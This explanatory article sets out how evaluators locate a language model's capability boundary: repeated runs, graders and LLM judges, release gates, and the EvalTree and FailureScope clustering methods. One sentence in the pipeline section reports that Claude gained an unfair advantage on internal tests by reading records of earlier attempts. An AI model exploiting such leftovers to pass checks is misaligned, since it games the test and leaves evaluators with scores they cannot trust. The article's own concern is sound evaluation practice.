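# Measuring where a deployed language model's competence ends

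## What a capability boundary is and how an evaluation pipeline looks for it

A language model's capability boundary is the region of tasks where it goes from reliably succeeding to reliably failing. Before companies deploy a new version of a model, they test it, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. The result is usually a single number, the share of tasks passed, which gives little idea of where the boundary lies. Evaluators look for the boundary with a longer sequence of steps, often called a pipeline.

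Suppose an online shop's support assistant passes 900 of 1,000 test tasks. The test includes 900 routine requests, such as tracking a parcel or changing an address, and the assistant passes 855 of them, or 95%. The other 100 tasks are refunds across currencies, such as when a customer paid in yen and the shop keeps its books in euros. The assistant passes 45 of those. Its overall pass rate is still 90% because these refunds make up only a tenth of the test. If the shop expanded abroad and such refunds grew to 40% of all requests, the same assistant would pass 75%.

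Real results can be more lopsided than this. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models 45 auditing jobs, each of which required filling in a spreadsheet of evidence from a folder of company records. The pass rate across all models was about 43%, but it was 94.5% for checking that the company's journal entries were complete and 4.2% for accounts receivable, the money customers owe the company.

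### The basic terms

The pass probability of a prompt is the chance that the model answers it correctly on one try. Evaluators can't observe it directly, so they estimate it by running the prompt many times and taking the share of correct answers. For example, a refund request that the model handles correctly in 19 of 20 runs has an estimated pass probability of 0.95.

The assistant failed 100 tasks, and 55 of them were currency refunds. Those 55 form a failure cluster, which is a group of failed tasks that share a skill, an error pattern or a set of models that fail them. The other 45 failures were spread across 900 routine requests and may have nothing in common.

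A boundary sample is a prompt that a given model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, ideally about half the time. For example, the assistant might always convert the refund for a whole order correctly, never manage it when the customer returns two items out of three and used a discount code, and get a plain partial return right half the time. The plain partial return is then a boundary sample. How close the pass rate must be to one half is a matter of convention. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, look for pass probabilities near 0.5, while *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) uses an admittedly ad hoc band from 30% to 90%. That band applies to a model's accuracy on a whole level of puzzles, which is a looser notion, since a level with 50% accuracy may consist of puzzles the model always solves and puzzles it never solves.

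An out-of-distribution case is a task that differs in kind from those used to evaluate the model. If all 1,000 test tasks consisted of typed text and a customer sends a photograph of a crumpled receipt, the 90% score doesn't predict how well the model will handle it. A currency refund is not out-of-distribution, even if the model handles it badly, because the test contains a hundred of them.

People's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to where a model fails. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) introduced the phrase "jagged frontier" to describe how tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of the limit of what AI does well. Consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks inside the frontier than consultants without it, but were 19% less likely to solve a task chosen to lie outside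 it.

Models much newer than GPT-4 are still uneven. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people solved 96.1% of a set of visual puzzles, and the best of six models solved 10.6%. The audit results of Huang and colleagues suggest that a task's difficulty for people still helps somewhat to predict how well models will do it. The three kinds of job with the longest estimated times also had the three lowest pass rates. But pass rates can differ widely between jobs with the same estimate. Checking journal entries for completeness and documenting fixed assets both take an auditor an estimated two to four hours, and the models passed 94.5% of the first and 54.2% of the second.

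*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses "capability boundary" in a different sense, to mean the benchmark score that only the top 2% or so of models exceed at a given amount of computing power spent on initial training. For 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the paper puts this score at 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems. These estimates help developers budget training runs, but because they describe a population of models, they cannot show which requests a particular model gets wrong.

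### Why one run per task is not enough

Suppose the makers of the support assistant run each of the 100 currency refunds once and 45 pass. The assistant might handle those 45 correctly every time and always fail the other 55, or it might have a 45% chance of passing each of the 100. Running the tasks again distinguishes the two cases. A consistent assistant passes the same 45, while an inconsistent one passes only about 20 tasks both times (0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20). The two cases also need different fixes. Consistent failure points to something missing, perhaps a rule about which day's exchange rate applies. An inconsistent assistant can do the task but sometimes doesn't, so a retry or a second check might be enough.

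Two models in the audit study come close to this invented pair. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had nearly the same average, 29% and 28%. Over eight runs, Gemini passed 18% of the tasks every time and 44% at least once. There was no task that Kimi passed every time, but it passed 58% at least once. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, averaged 69%. It passed 20 of the 45 tasks in all eight runs, 19 in only some runs and 6 in none.

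Single runs are nonetheless standard practice in research on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested this practice by running three models on 500 software repair tasks, ten times for each of twelve set-ups. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words. A reported gain of two or three points from one run may therefore be luck.

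The average score can also stay the same while results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer's on-screen controls, one model scored 52.5% on two consecutive runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different result the second time. The share of results that change varies considerably. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which has models drive particle-physics software, 82.5% of model-task pairs had the same result in all five runs. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of diagnosing the root causes of faults, a weaker model solved 32% to 36% of cases in only one or two of three passes, compared with 7% to 8% for a stronger model.

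The number of runs needed depends on the precision wanted. The standard error of an estimated pass probability p after n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the true probability is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.16 after ten runs and 0.08 after forty runs, the number of runs Wang and colleagues use.

Some research suggests that most failures are consistent, meaning that a model tends to get the same questions wrong each time. *MortarBench* (2026), a test on mortgage applications, posed each question with two different sets of documents. For one Gemini model, an error on the second set was 10.7 times as likely after an error on the first as after a correct answer. For other models, the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. The paper attributes the overwhelming majority of errors to false beliefs in the model, but the ratio isn't enough to establish that. If a model had a 50% chance of being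 right on each of a tenth of the questions and a 99% chance on each of the rest, the ratio would be about twelve without any false beliefs. The figures do show that errors are concentrated on particular questions, but telling random guesses from fixed mistakes requires running each question more times.

### The pipeline in order

The first step is to collect tasks. Public benchmarks are quick to obtain and allow comparison with other models, but the model may have seen their questions in training. Tests that the team writes itself can cover the product's own rules. Production logs, which record what real users asked, contain requests that nobody thought to write a test for, but they don't include correct answers. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Claude developer Anthropic, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures found in the bug tracker and support queue.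 Two experts should independently agree on whether an answer passes. The set should also include cases on both sides of a rule, such as refunds the support assistant should refuse and refunds it should pay. A set built from complaints overstates failure, so its pass rate doesn't estimate how often customers get a good answer.

Next the team runs every task several times, each time from a clean start. Leftovers from earlier runs can distort the result. On some internal tests, Anthropic's engineers saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of previous attempts. They also warn that when a current model fails a task in all of a hundred runs, the task is usually broken. So the team should check the test before counting a consistent failure as a weakness of the model. *Best Practice* (2026) also calls for several trials per task and a record of how many. It is the work of the International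 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an official body whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

The pipeline then grades the answers. An exact check compares each answer with a stored one, such as a refund of €84.20. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the stored answer was 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less restrictive set-up, the score was 95%. An evaluator can also run code to check the result. For a programming task, the evaluator runs the finished program against tests, and for the support assistant, a script can check the database for the refund. An LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's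 answers, can assess what a script cannot, such as whether the assistant explained the refund clearly.

A judge can give consistent verdicts and still measure the wrong thing. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer service conversations for an airline and a shop. Asked twice about the same conversation, the judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with a check of the final database on only 56.2% of conversations. Human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what it was given to read. A stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

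A simple rule that used no model also caught all 11. It checked whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one happened. The benchmark specifies whether a change is needed, information a live service lacks, and 11 cases is a small sample. Still, the result is a good reason to follow the International Network's advice and compare a judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample before relying on the judge.

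Grading is easier when the judge has the correct answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions that are easy for people, gave its judge a reference answer or marking scheme for every question. A model from another company then reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly right. That audit could not find wrong answers that the judge had marked right.

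The boundary also depends on what counts as a pass. On accounts receivable, the models in Huang and colleagues' study passed only 4.2% of the time, although they met between 79% and 89% of the individual marking criteria. The pass rate is so low because missing one criterion fails the whole spreadsheet. An auditor would probably want that rule for work they have to sign, but might not for a first draft.

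After grading, the team groups the failures. In the invented example, somebody had already labelled the currency refunds, which made the cluster easy to see. Usually nobody has, so people read the records of failed runs to find what they share. The auditors who did this for Huang and colleagues found, among other patterns, that models accepted a client's own report of cash received when the task required a bank statement, which a label such as "accounts receivable" would not have revealed.

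Within a cluster, the team looks for boundary samples by making failed tasks a little easier and passed tasks a little harder until the model passes only some of the time. These prompts are sensitive to small changes in the model's ability, which clearly shift the pass rate on a prompt it passes half the time but hardly affect one it passes 99% of the time.

The next step is to flag unfamiliar requests, such as the photographed receipt, by comparing what users send with what the tests contain. Until the team has tested such requests, it has no pass rate for them, and the cautious choice is to hand them to a person.

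The team then computes a pass rate for each group of tasks, with its margin of error. A score of 45 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 55%, whereas 855 out of 900 on the routine requests puts the true rate within 1.5 percentage points of 95%. The team may also measure consistency (how far repeated runs agree), robustness (how well performance holds when the wording, data format or tools change but the task does not), calibration (how closely the model's stated confidence matches its success rate) and discrimination (how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones). Consistency is especially important in customer service. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each try has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

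If a new version of the assistant passes 875 routine requests and 25 currency refunds, the total is still 900, so the average doesn't show that refunds have become much worse. A release gate, the set of conditions a new version must meet before it replaces the old one, therefore needs separate conditions for different groups of tasks. Teams can apply the same idea to smaller changes. *Continuous evals in CI*, from Anthropic, gives an example in which a fixed set of 20 to 50 tasks runs again whenever someone changes a coding assistant's configuration, and whether the change goes ahead depends on the result.

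Once the team fixes a failure, it adds the tests for it to the regression suite, which it reruns on every new version to find tasks that an earlier version handled and the new one does worse. Anthropic's engineers expect a pass rate of nearly 100% on this suite, so any drop signals a fault. They keep tests of things the agent cannot yet do in a separate set, where scores start low. Once the agent passes a test reliably, they move it to the regression suite. After release, monitoring and complaints reveal new failures, and the team repeats the process. If the shop fixes its currency refunds, those hundred tasks stay in the suite for every later version.

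## EvalTree: finding weak skills in benchmark results

EvalTree sorts a benchmark's tasks by the skill each one needs, then lists the skills at which a model does badly. It helps when nobody has labelled the tasks finely enough to show where failures cluster. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, solved 75.1% of the problems about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that require trigonometry to work out geometric relationships.

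### Building the tree

A language model first reads each task with its reference answer and writes a short phrase for the skill the task requires, leaving out its details. A question about a cubic equation might get the phrase "relating a polynomial's roots to its coefficients". In the paper's experiments, GPT-4o mini wrote these phrases.

A second model turns each phrase into an embedding, a vector (a long list of numbers) that represents its meaning. Phrases with similar meanings get vectors that are close together, so a program can group the tasks by the distances between their vectors.

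EvalTree groups the vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means places a chosen number of centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

K-means splits tasks into as many groups as the user specifies, even if the tasks don't form distinct groups. EvalTree therefore tries every number of groups from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the highest silhouette score, which measures how clearly the groups separate. A task's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other tasks in its group and b is its average distance to the tasks in the nearest other group. A task with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75, while a task closer to another group than to its own scores below zero. The score for the whole split is the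 average over all tasks.

EvalTree then splits each group in the same way, which produces a tree of narrower and narrower groups. It stops wherever no split has a positive score. Finally, a language model describes each group by summarising the descriptions directly below it, working up from single tasks to the whole benchmark. None of these steps uses the results of the model being tested, so the same tree can be used for many models.

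### Deciding which skills are weak

The user sets a threshold, such as 60%, and EvalTree looks for groups where the model's accuracy falls below it by more than chance would easily explain. It does this with a binomial test, which assumes that the model has exactly a 60% chance of solving each task and computes the probability of a result at least as bad as the one observed. For r right answers out of n tasks and a threshold τ, this probability is

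p = Σ C(n, i) τⁱ (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to r,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of n.

If the model gets 16 of 40 tasks right, p is about 0.008, which is strong evidence of a weakness. If it gets 4 of 10 right, its accuracy is also 40%, but p is about 0.17. This is weak evidence, because a model with a true pass rate of 60% would get four or fewer right about one time in six. EvalTree requires p below 0.05 by default. In a group of five tasks, the smallest it considers, the model would have to fail all five to meet that threshold, because one right answer raises p to about 0.09.

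EvalTree lists a group as a weakness only if accuracy is significantly below the threshold both on that group and on every group directly below it, ignoring any subgroups with fewer than 20 tasks. This stops a broad label from hiding a narrower problem. Suppose the support assistant's 100 currency refunds consist of 40 whole-order refunds, of which it gets 36 right, and 60 partial refunds, of which it gets 9 right. Its overall accuracy of 45% is well below the 60% threshold, but it handles whole orders well, so EvalTree doesn't list currency refunds. It moves down a level and lists partial refunds, provided the assistant is also weak at the main kinds of partial refund. Once EvalTree lists a group, it goes no further down that branch, so no task counts towards two weaknesses.

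### Tests on mathematics and chat

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. In TextDiff, a language model receives 50 tasks that the tested model failed and 50 that it solved, then lists 20 likely weaknesses. QualEval uses a language model to write one flat list of 20 skills for the whole benchmark, then assigns each task to two of them. Both methods report the lowest-scoring skills as the tested model's weaknesses.

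The first comparison checked whether models did badly at the skills each method listed as weaknesses. For MATH, each method identified weaknesses using 4,000 problems, and the researchers measured accuracy on the relevant problems among another 1,000. The models were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and DART-Math-Llama3-8B, two small open models from 2024. EvalTree consistently identified the skills with the lowest accuracy. TextDiff was less precise. For example, it listed matrices and determinants as a weakness of Llama 3.1, but the model solved 60% of the new problems on that topic, compared with 48.7% of the new problems overall.

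EvalTree also did best on 10,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Most of these requests have no single right answer, so GPT-4o mini judged whether Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 2 2B had given the better response. A weakness here was a type of request where Llama's response won unusually rarely.

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so these comparisons can't show what a method missed. To measure that, Zeng and colleagues invented results for an imaginary model with ten planted weaknesses. In one version, the model had a 70% chance of solving a problem that needed none of the ten skills, a 14% chance if it needed one and a 2.8% chance if it needed two. They scored each list of weaknesses on precision (roughly, how much of what it covers involves a planted weakness), recall (how much of the planted weaknesses it covers) and F1, the harmonic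 mean of the two. For lists of ten weaknesses on MATH, the scores were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

TextDiff and QualEval missed very little because they named broad topics. One planted weakness was the use of Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. EvalTree named the formulas, while QualEval's nearest entry covered linear, polynomial and quadratic equations in general. The test suits EvalTree because every planted weakness was a skill, and EvalTree groups questions by skill. A real model might fail on long questions, or on questions that require an unusual answer format, and a list of skills could easily miss those weaknesses.

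EvalTree was also the cheapest method. The language model calls needed to find 20 weaknesses on MATH cost about 20 times as much with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and 8 times as much with QualEval.

### Training on the weak skills

If the listed weaknesses are real, training on them should help more than training on the subject in general. Zeng and colleagues used EvalTree to find nine weak skills for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, with a threshold of 40%. GPT-4o mini then wrote 128 new problems that required those skills, with solutions. Training on these raised Llama's accuracy from 48.7% to 52.4%, averaged over five runs. This gain was 2.5 times the gain from training on 128 problems written for general mathematical reasoning. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data science programming, the same approach raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B from 29.2% to 36.9%.

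Those gains were on new tasks from the same benchmark. In *CRAFT*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in four small open models using one collection of legal and financial questions, trained each model on about 1,000 examples, and measured the results on 13 other benchmarks. Compared with examples generated from randomly chosen questions, examples targeting the weaknesses EvalTree found gave a higher average score in five of the eight combinations of model and field, and a lower one in three. The differences ranged from 0.7 points lower to 3.2 points higher. Targeting weak skills therefore seems to be much less dependable when the gains have to carry over to different benchmarks.

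CRAFT, Gupta and colleagues' own method, had the best average in seven of the eight combinations. It builds its tree from individual marking criteria instead of whole questions. A model might fail a finance question because it took a figure from the wrong line of the accounts or because it left out the units. EvalTree can't distinguish these two failures because it assigns each question a single skill.

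### When the marking is at fault

A model can also score badly on a group because of how people judge the answers. Zeng and colleagues ranked 64 models within each group of requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' replies. In a group labelled "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication", GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, two much weaker models.

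An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the requests in this group as toxic, compared with 4.7% across the whole site. When one reply was toxic and the other wasn't, often because the model had refused, voters in this group chose the toxic one 86.8% of the time. GPT-4's apparent weakness therefore largely reflected voters' dislike of refusals. Training a model to fix this weakness would have made it more willing to write toxic text.

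### Testing many groups at once

EvalTree tests every group in the tree, and the more groups it tests, the more will look weak by chance. Suppose a tree has 100 groups and the model's true pass rate is 60% in all of them. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would still flag about five groups. The rule about subgroups removes some of these false alarms, but not those in groups without large subgroups.

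Zeng and colleagues do not correct for this. They suggest that users allow for it when choosing the threshold, which partly works. For a group of 40 tasks with a true pass rate of 60%, lowering the threshold from 60% to 50% cuts the chance of a false alarm from about 4% to about 0.1%. But EvalTree would then miss most groups with a true pass rate of 50%, which the user may well want to know about.

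The standard alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides the required p by the number of tests. With 100 groups, p would have to be below 0.0005 instead of 0.05. In the earlier example, 16 right out of 40 would no longer count as a weakness, but 13 or fewer would. This correction is strict, particularly since the groups in a tree overlap. If there are enough fresh tasks, checking the flagged groups on them is probably better.

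For the WildChat requests, the judge compares each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and EvalTree counts the two verdicts as separate trials. This is another problem with the test, because two verdicts on the same pair are far from independent. Sixteen wins in 40 trials could come from only 20 requests, and the p-value would overstate the evidence.

Zeng and colleagues tested only models from 2023 and 2024. In *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) reran EvalTree on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of four benchmarks, they used 1,500 tasks to find weak groups and another 1,500 to check them. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, models scored between 3.8 and 22.5 points lower on the weak groups than they did overall, so EvalTree had found real weaknesses. On the other three benchmarks, the gap was usually under 5 points, and in two cases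 the model did better on the supposedly weak groups than it did overall.

Chen and colleagues also used a rank correlation to check whether the groups kept their order from worst to least bad. It is 1 if the order stays the same and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. On BBH it ranged from −0.87 to 0.42, and on DROP, a reading test, from 0.50 to 1.00. Many of these values are possible with a ranking of only four or five groups, so the individual figures are noisy. Even so, a team with time to fix only one weakness shouldn't choose it by EvalTree's order.

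The correlation for their own method, TIDE, was at least 0.70 throughout. TIDE uses models' actual scores to choose its splits, whereas EvalTree uses only the content of the tasks. But using scores doesn't seem to be the reason for the steadier order. In one experiment, random splits gave a correlation of 0.93, almost the same as TIDE's 0.94, although the groups they produced were hardly weak. Dropping a rule that favours groups of similar size lowered the correlation to 0.55, which suggests that much of the instability comes from small groups.

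### How the wording shapes the groups

The groups depend on how a language model phrases each skill. In *COMPREHEND*, Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used 256 real user requests to measure how well the resulting descriptions fit. They drew two requests at random from a group and had GPT-5.4 Mini estimate how much of the group's description applied to each. On average, 22.6% of the description applied to the worse-fitting request. This rose to 32.9% when they changed the instructions for writing the phrases and descriptions but still grouped with K-means. Replacing the embedding model instead raised it only to 24.8%.

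COMPREHEND, the researchers' own method, reached 41.7% by pairing similar requests and writing a longer description of what each pair had in common. These figures are probably a little unfair to EvalTree, because the researchers made it split every group in two instead of using the silhouette score to choose the number of subgroups. The measure is also rough, since people who rated the same descriptions hardly agreed with one another.

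Some of EvalTree's labels are too vague to use. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, ran EvalTree on MATH for five open models. At the strictest setting, the first weakness for both Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B included using "advanced mathematical techniques to evaluate functions, derive patterns, and manipulate sequences and series". The two models have the same label because it comes from the same tree, and both may well be weak there, but a developer would have to read the problems to learn what to fix. The label for another of the models was much more useful because it named Vieta's formulas.

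### Grouping critiques instead of tasks

*SkillVerse* also builds a tree, but from comments on the model's answers. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a judge model compare two models' answers and write a critique, which they split into single claims, such as that a model failed to write in an engaging tone. The program then merges the claims about the most similar tasks into larger and larger groups. One answer can therefore count as a success for its content and a failure for its tone, which EvalTree doesn't allow.

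The drawback is a heavier reliance on the judge. When Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o judged the same 1,000 pairs of answers, their verdicts correlated at only 0.65. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the groups SkillVerse identified as weak usually scored close to the model's average.

### Skills the benchmark does not test

EvalTree can list a skill only if the benchmark contains tasks that need it. If MATH has no problems on some branch of statistics, that branch can't appear in the tree, however badly the model does at it. Placing new tasks in an existing tree doesn't solve this. Zeng and colleagues assigned each new task to the group with the nearest centre, so even a task unlike anything in the benchmark would be put in an existing group and given that group's score.

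Tian and colleagues tried to overcome this limit by using known weaknesses to predict new ones. They gave GPT-4o a report of Gemini 1.5 Flash's scores by skill and asked it to suggest other tasks that Gemini might fail. People then wrote 150 prompts for each of the more practical suggestions. Gemini succeeded on 55% of them, compared with 77% when GPT-4o had made its suggestions without seeing the scores. GPT-4o correctly predicted that Gemini would struggle to include or avoid words according to logical rules, which Gemini did successfully only 14.8% of the time. People still had to write and run the tests, whereas later methods use a language model to do this.

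## FailureScope: grouping tasks by which models fail them

FailureScope groups benchmark tasks by which models fail them. EvalTree would put two refund questions together if they needed similar skills, but FailureScope would put a refund question with a recipe if the same models got both wrong. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, argues that the list of models that fail a task is a better guide to the kind of failure than the task's content. Here is an invented example with six tasks and four models:

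| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out a partial refund in yen | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Scale a recipe from four people to seven | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Find the last day of a 45-day notice period | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Explain the refund policy in exactly 40 words | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Write a birthday poem without the letter "e" | fail | pass | pass | fail |
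| Summarise a lease in three sentences of equal length | fail | pass | pass | fail |

Models B and D fail the first three tasks, which all need arithmetic. Models A and D fail the other three, which all restrict the form of the answer. Sorting by subject would have put the two refund tasks together, although different models fail them. Model C passes everything and model D fails everything, so their results don't help separate the groups.

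### From results to clusters

The method starts with a table like this one, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so that each task's row shows which models failed it. Saban took 2,664 tasks from six public benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science questions), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), HumanEval and MBPP (short Python programs) and IFEval (following precise instructions). Saban ran six of the 18 models directly and took the results for the other twelve, all open models, from an archived public leaderboard.

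Saban then kept only the tasks that at least one of four frontier models failed, which left 1,253. The four were GPT-5.4, its small version GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku.

The leaderboard covered only three of the six benchmarks, and 55.2% of the table's entries were missing. FailureScope fills each gap with the model's average, so a model that passed 60% of the tasks it was tested on gets 0.6 for every other task.

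Next, FailureScope adds an embedding of each task's text. It scales the embedding and the row of results to the same length, multiplies the embedding by 0.1 and the results by 0.9, and joins them into one vector. In the squared distance between two tasks, a difference in results therefore counts 81 times as much as an equal difference in embeddings (0.9² / 0.1²). UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring tasks close together, then compresses each vector to 30 numbers.

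HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, looks for areas where many of these points lie close together. The hdbscan documentation's *How HDBSCAN Works* compares these areas to islands in a sea of scattered points. The algorithm first measures each point's core distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. It then redefines the distance between two points as the largest of their actual distance and their two core distances. This moves isolated points further from everything else and keeps crowded points the same distance from each other.

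HDBSCAN then links the points and removes the links from longest to shortest, so the data breaks into progressively smaller groups. If a piece that breaks off is below a minimum size (ten tasks in FailureScope), its points count as strays and the larger group is still treated as the same group. The algorithm keeps the groups that last longest as links are removed and marks all other points as noise. Unlike k-means, which EvalTree uses, HDBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance, and it can leave a task out of every cluster.

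Finally, GPT-5.4 reads the five tasks nearest the centre of each cluster and writes a label, such as "Age-Related Word Problems". The frontier models failed at most 20% of the tasks in that cluster, while Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, failed them all.

Saban reports 25 clusters, with 3% of tasks left over as noise, and says that 86.7% of the clusters contain tasks from more than one benchmark. But no whole number of clusters out of 25 gives 86.7%. Thirteen out of 15 does, and Saban mentions an earlier version with 15 clusters, so the percentage may come from that version.

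The labels are only moderately reliable. When GPT-5.4-nano checked a sample of tasks from the 15-cluster version against their cluster's label, 54.7% matched, compared with 93.3% for arithmetic clusters.

### Probable marking errors

All four frontier models failed 836 of the 1,253 tasks, 809 of them from MMLU and MBPP. On MMLU, all four failed 356 of the 500 questions, or 71%. Four models guessing independently among four options would all be wrong only 32% of the time (0.75⁴). GPT-4o, an older model, scored 88.7% on MMLU according to a list on OpenAI's user forum, *Education level interpretation of Gpt-4o's benchmarks*.

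The MBPP results look just as implausible. All four models failed 453 of the 500 MBPP tasks, but only 4 of the 164 in HumanEval, which also asks for short Python functions. A fault in the grading seems the most likely explanation.

The fault on MMLU seems not to have affected the open models. In a cluster about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the tasks and Llama-3 70B, an open model from 2024, failed 7%. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the leaderboard used its own marking method, which compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers instead of reading an answer the model had written. Such choices can change scores considerably. LLaMA 65B scored 48.8% on MMLU with one marking program and 63.7% with another. Combining results from different marking methods in one table can therefore create differences between models that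 are unrelated to ability.

The missing results make this worse. Three missing benchmarks for twelve models would account for only about a third of the entries, so many of the open models' MMLU results must be missing too. Suppose all six models that Saban ran failed both an MMLU question and an MBPP task, and no open model took either. Once FailureScope fills the gaps with averages, the two tasks have identical rows. They can easily end up in the same cluster, which then counts as spanning two benchmarks. Saban reports clusters that mix MMLU with MBPP and takes them as evidence of a shared weakness.

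Some of the other clusters are probably separate because their tasks are worded differently. Astronomy, business ethics and Python functions each have a cluster in which the frontier models failed 91% to 97% of the tasks and the open models have no results. The failure patterns in these three clusters are almost the same, so FailureScope was in effect grouping the tasks by subject.

### How distinct the clusters are

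The clusters overlap a good deal, with an average silhouette score of 0.119. A task with that score is, on average, 88% as far from the other tasks in its own cluster as from those in the nearest other cluster.

Saban reports choosing the 0.1 weight on meaning by silhouette score, but a weight of 0.3 scored 0.28 and a weight of zero scored 0.21. Those settings left at least 20% of the tasks as noise, which may be a better reason to reject them. Filling the gaps with averages also gave the lowest silhouette score of the five methods Saban tried. Filling them with zeros scored 0.774, though this may only mean that tasks with the same gaps look alike. *SkillEval* (2026) compared three families of clustering methods on benchmark skills and concluded that neat clusters are not reliably more useful for diagnosis.

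Saban's answer to doubts about the low score is a permutation test. It shuffles each model's results among the tasks, which keeps the model's pass rate but destroys any tendency for models to fail the same tasks. It then recalculates the silhouette score with every task still in its original cluster. Over 1,000 shuffles, the average was −0.085, and none reached the 0.140 that the real results scored in this run. (The run produced 23 clusters, which is why its score differs from 0.119.)

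The test shows that the clusters fit the real results better than shuffled ones, but it is easy to pass because HDBSCAN chose the clusters to fit the real results. Shuffling would lower the score even if those results had been random to begin with. A fairer test would rerun HDBSCAN after each shuffle and score the new clusters. Saban says doing this 1,000 times would have taken too much computation, but even 50 repetitions would have been informative.

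A second experiment, on conversations, produced much more distinct clusters. Saban ran five models on 363 tasks, five times each, and used each model's pass rate to count it as passing or failing a task. FailureScope grouped the tasks into six clusters with a silhouette score of 0.92, leaving out 26% as noise. All five models failed every task in the largest cluster, which had 162 tasks. Most of these were the deepest conversations in the test, whatever skill they required. In a cluster of ten tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2 passed them all, while the GPT and Claude models failed about 90%. Saban treats this as a lead to follow up because the cluster is so small. Only GPT-5.4 failed the tasks in another cluster of 21, and Saban suspects a fault in the test software.

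The high silhouette score does little to show that the tasks in a cluster expose the same weakness. Five models allow only 32 combinations of pass and fail, so many tasks have identical results. Grouping those tasks together gives a score close to 1 even if the models fail them for different reasons.

### Shared answers instead of shared skills

Models can also fail the same questions because the questions have the same correct answer. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mapped 5,761 reasoning questions by which of 1,348 models got them right. Questions close together on the map often had the same answer. In a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, one model got all 122 questions right when the answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong when it was "No". Another model did exactly the reverse. A method like FailureScope could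 easily split these puzzles into two clusters and label each as a skill.

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested this directly with 24 models and 500 MMLU questions. After overall ability, the strongest pattern in the results was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letter of the correct answer (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and hardly followed the question (−0.06 to 0.16). Much of the pattern came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time.

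Ali recommends asking each question once for every rotation of the answer options and counting it as correct only if the model is right every time. This would be a sensible precaution for FailureScope, which uses small models and two multiple-choice benchmarks. It matters less for the mathematics and programming tasks, which aren't multiple-choice.

### Choosing tests for a new model

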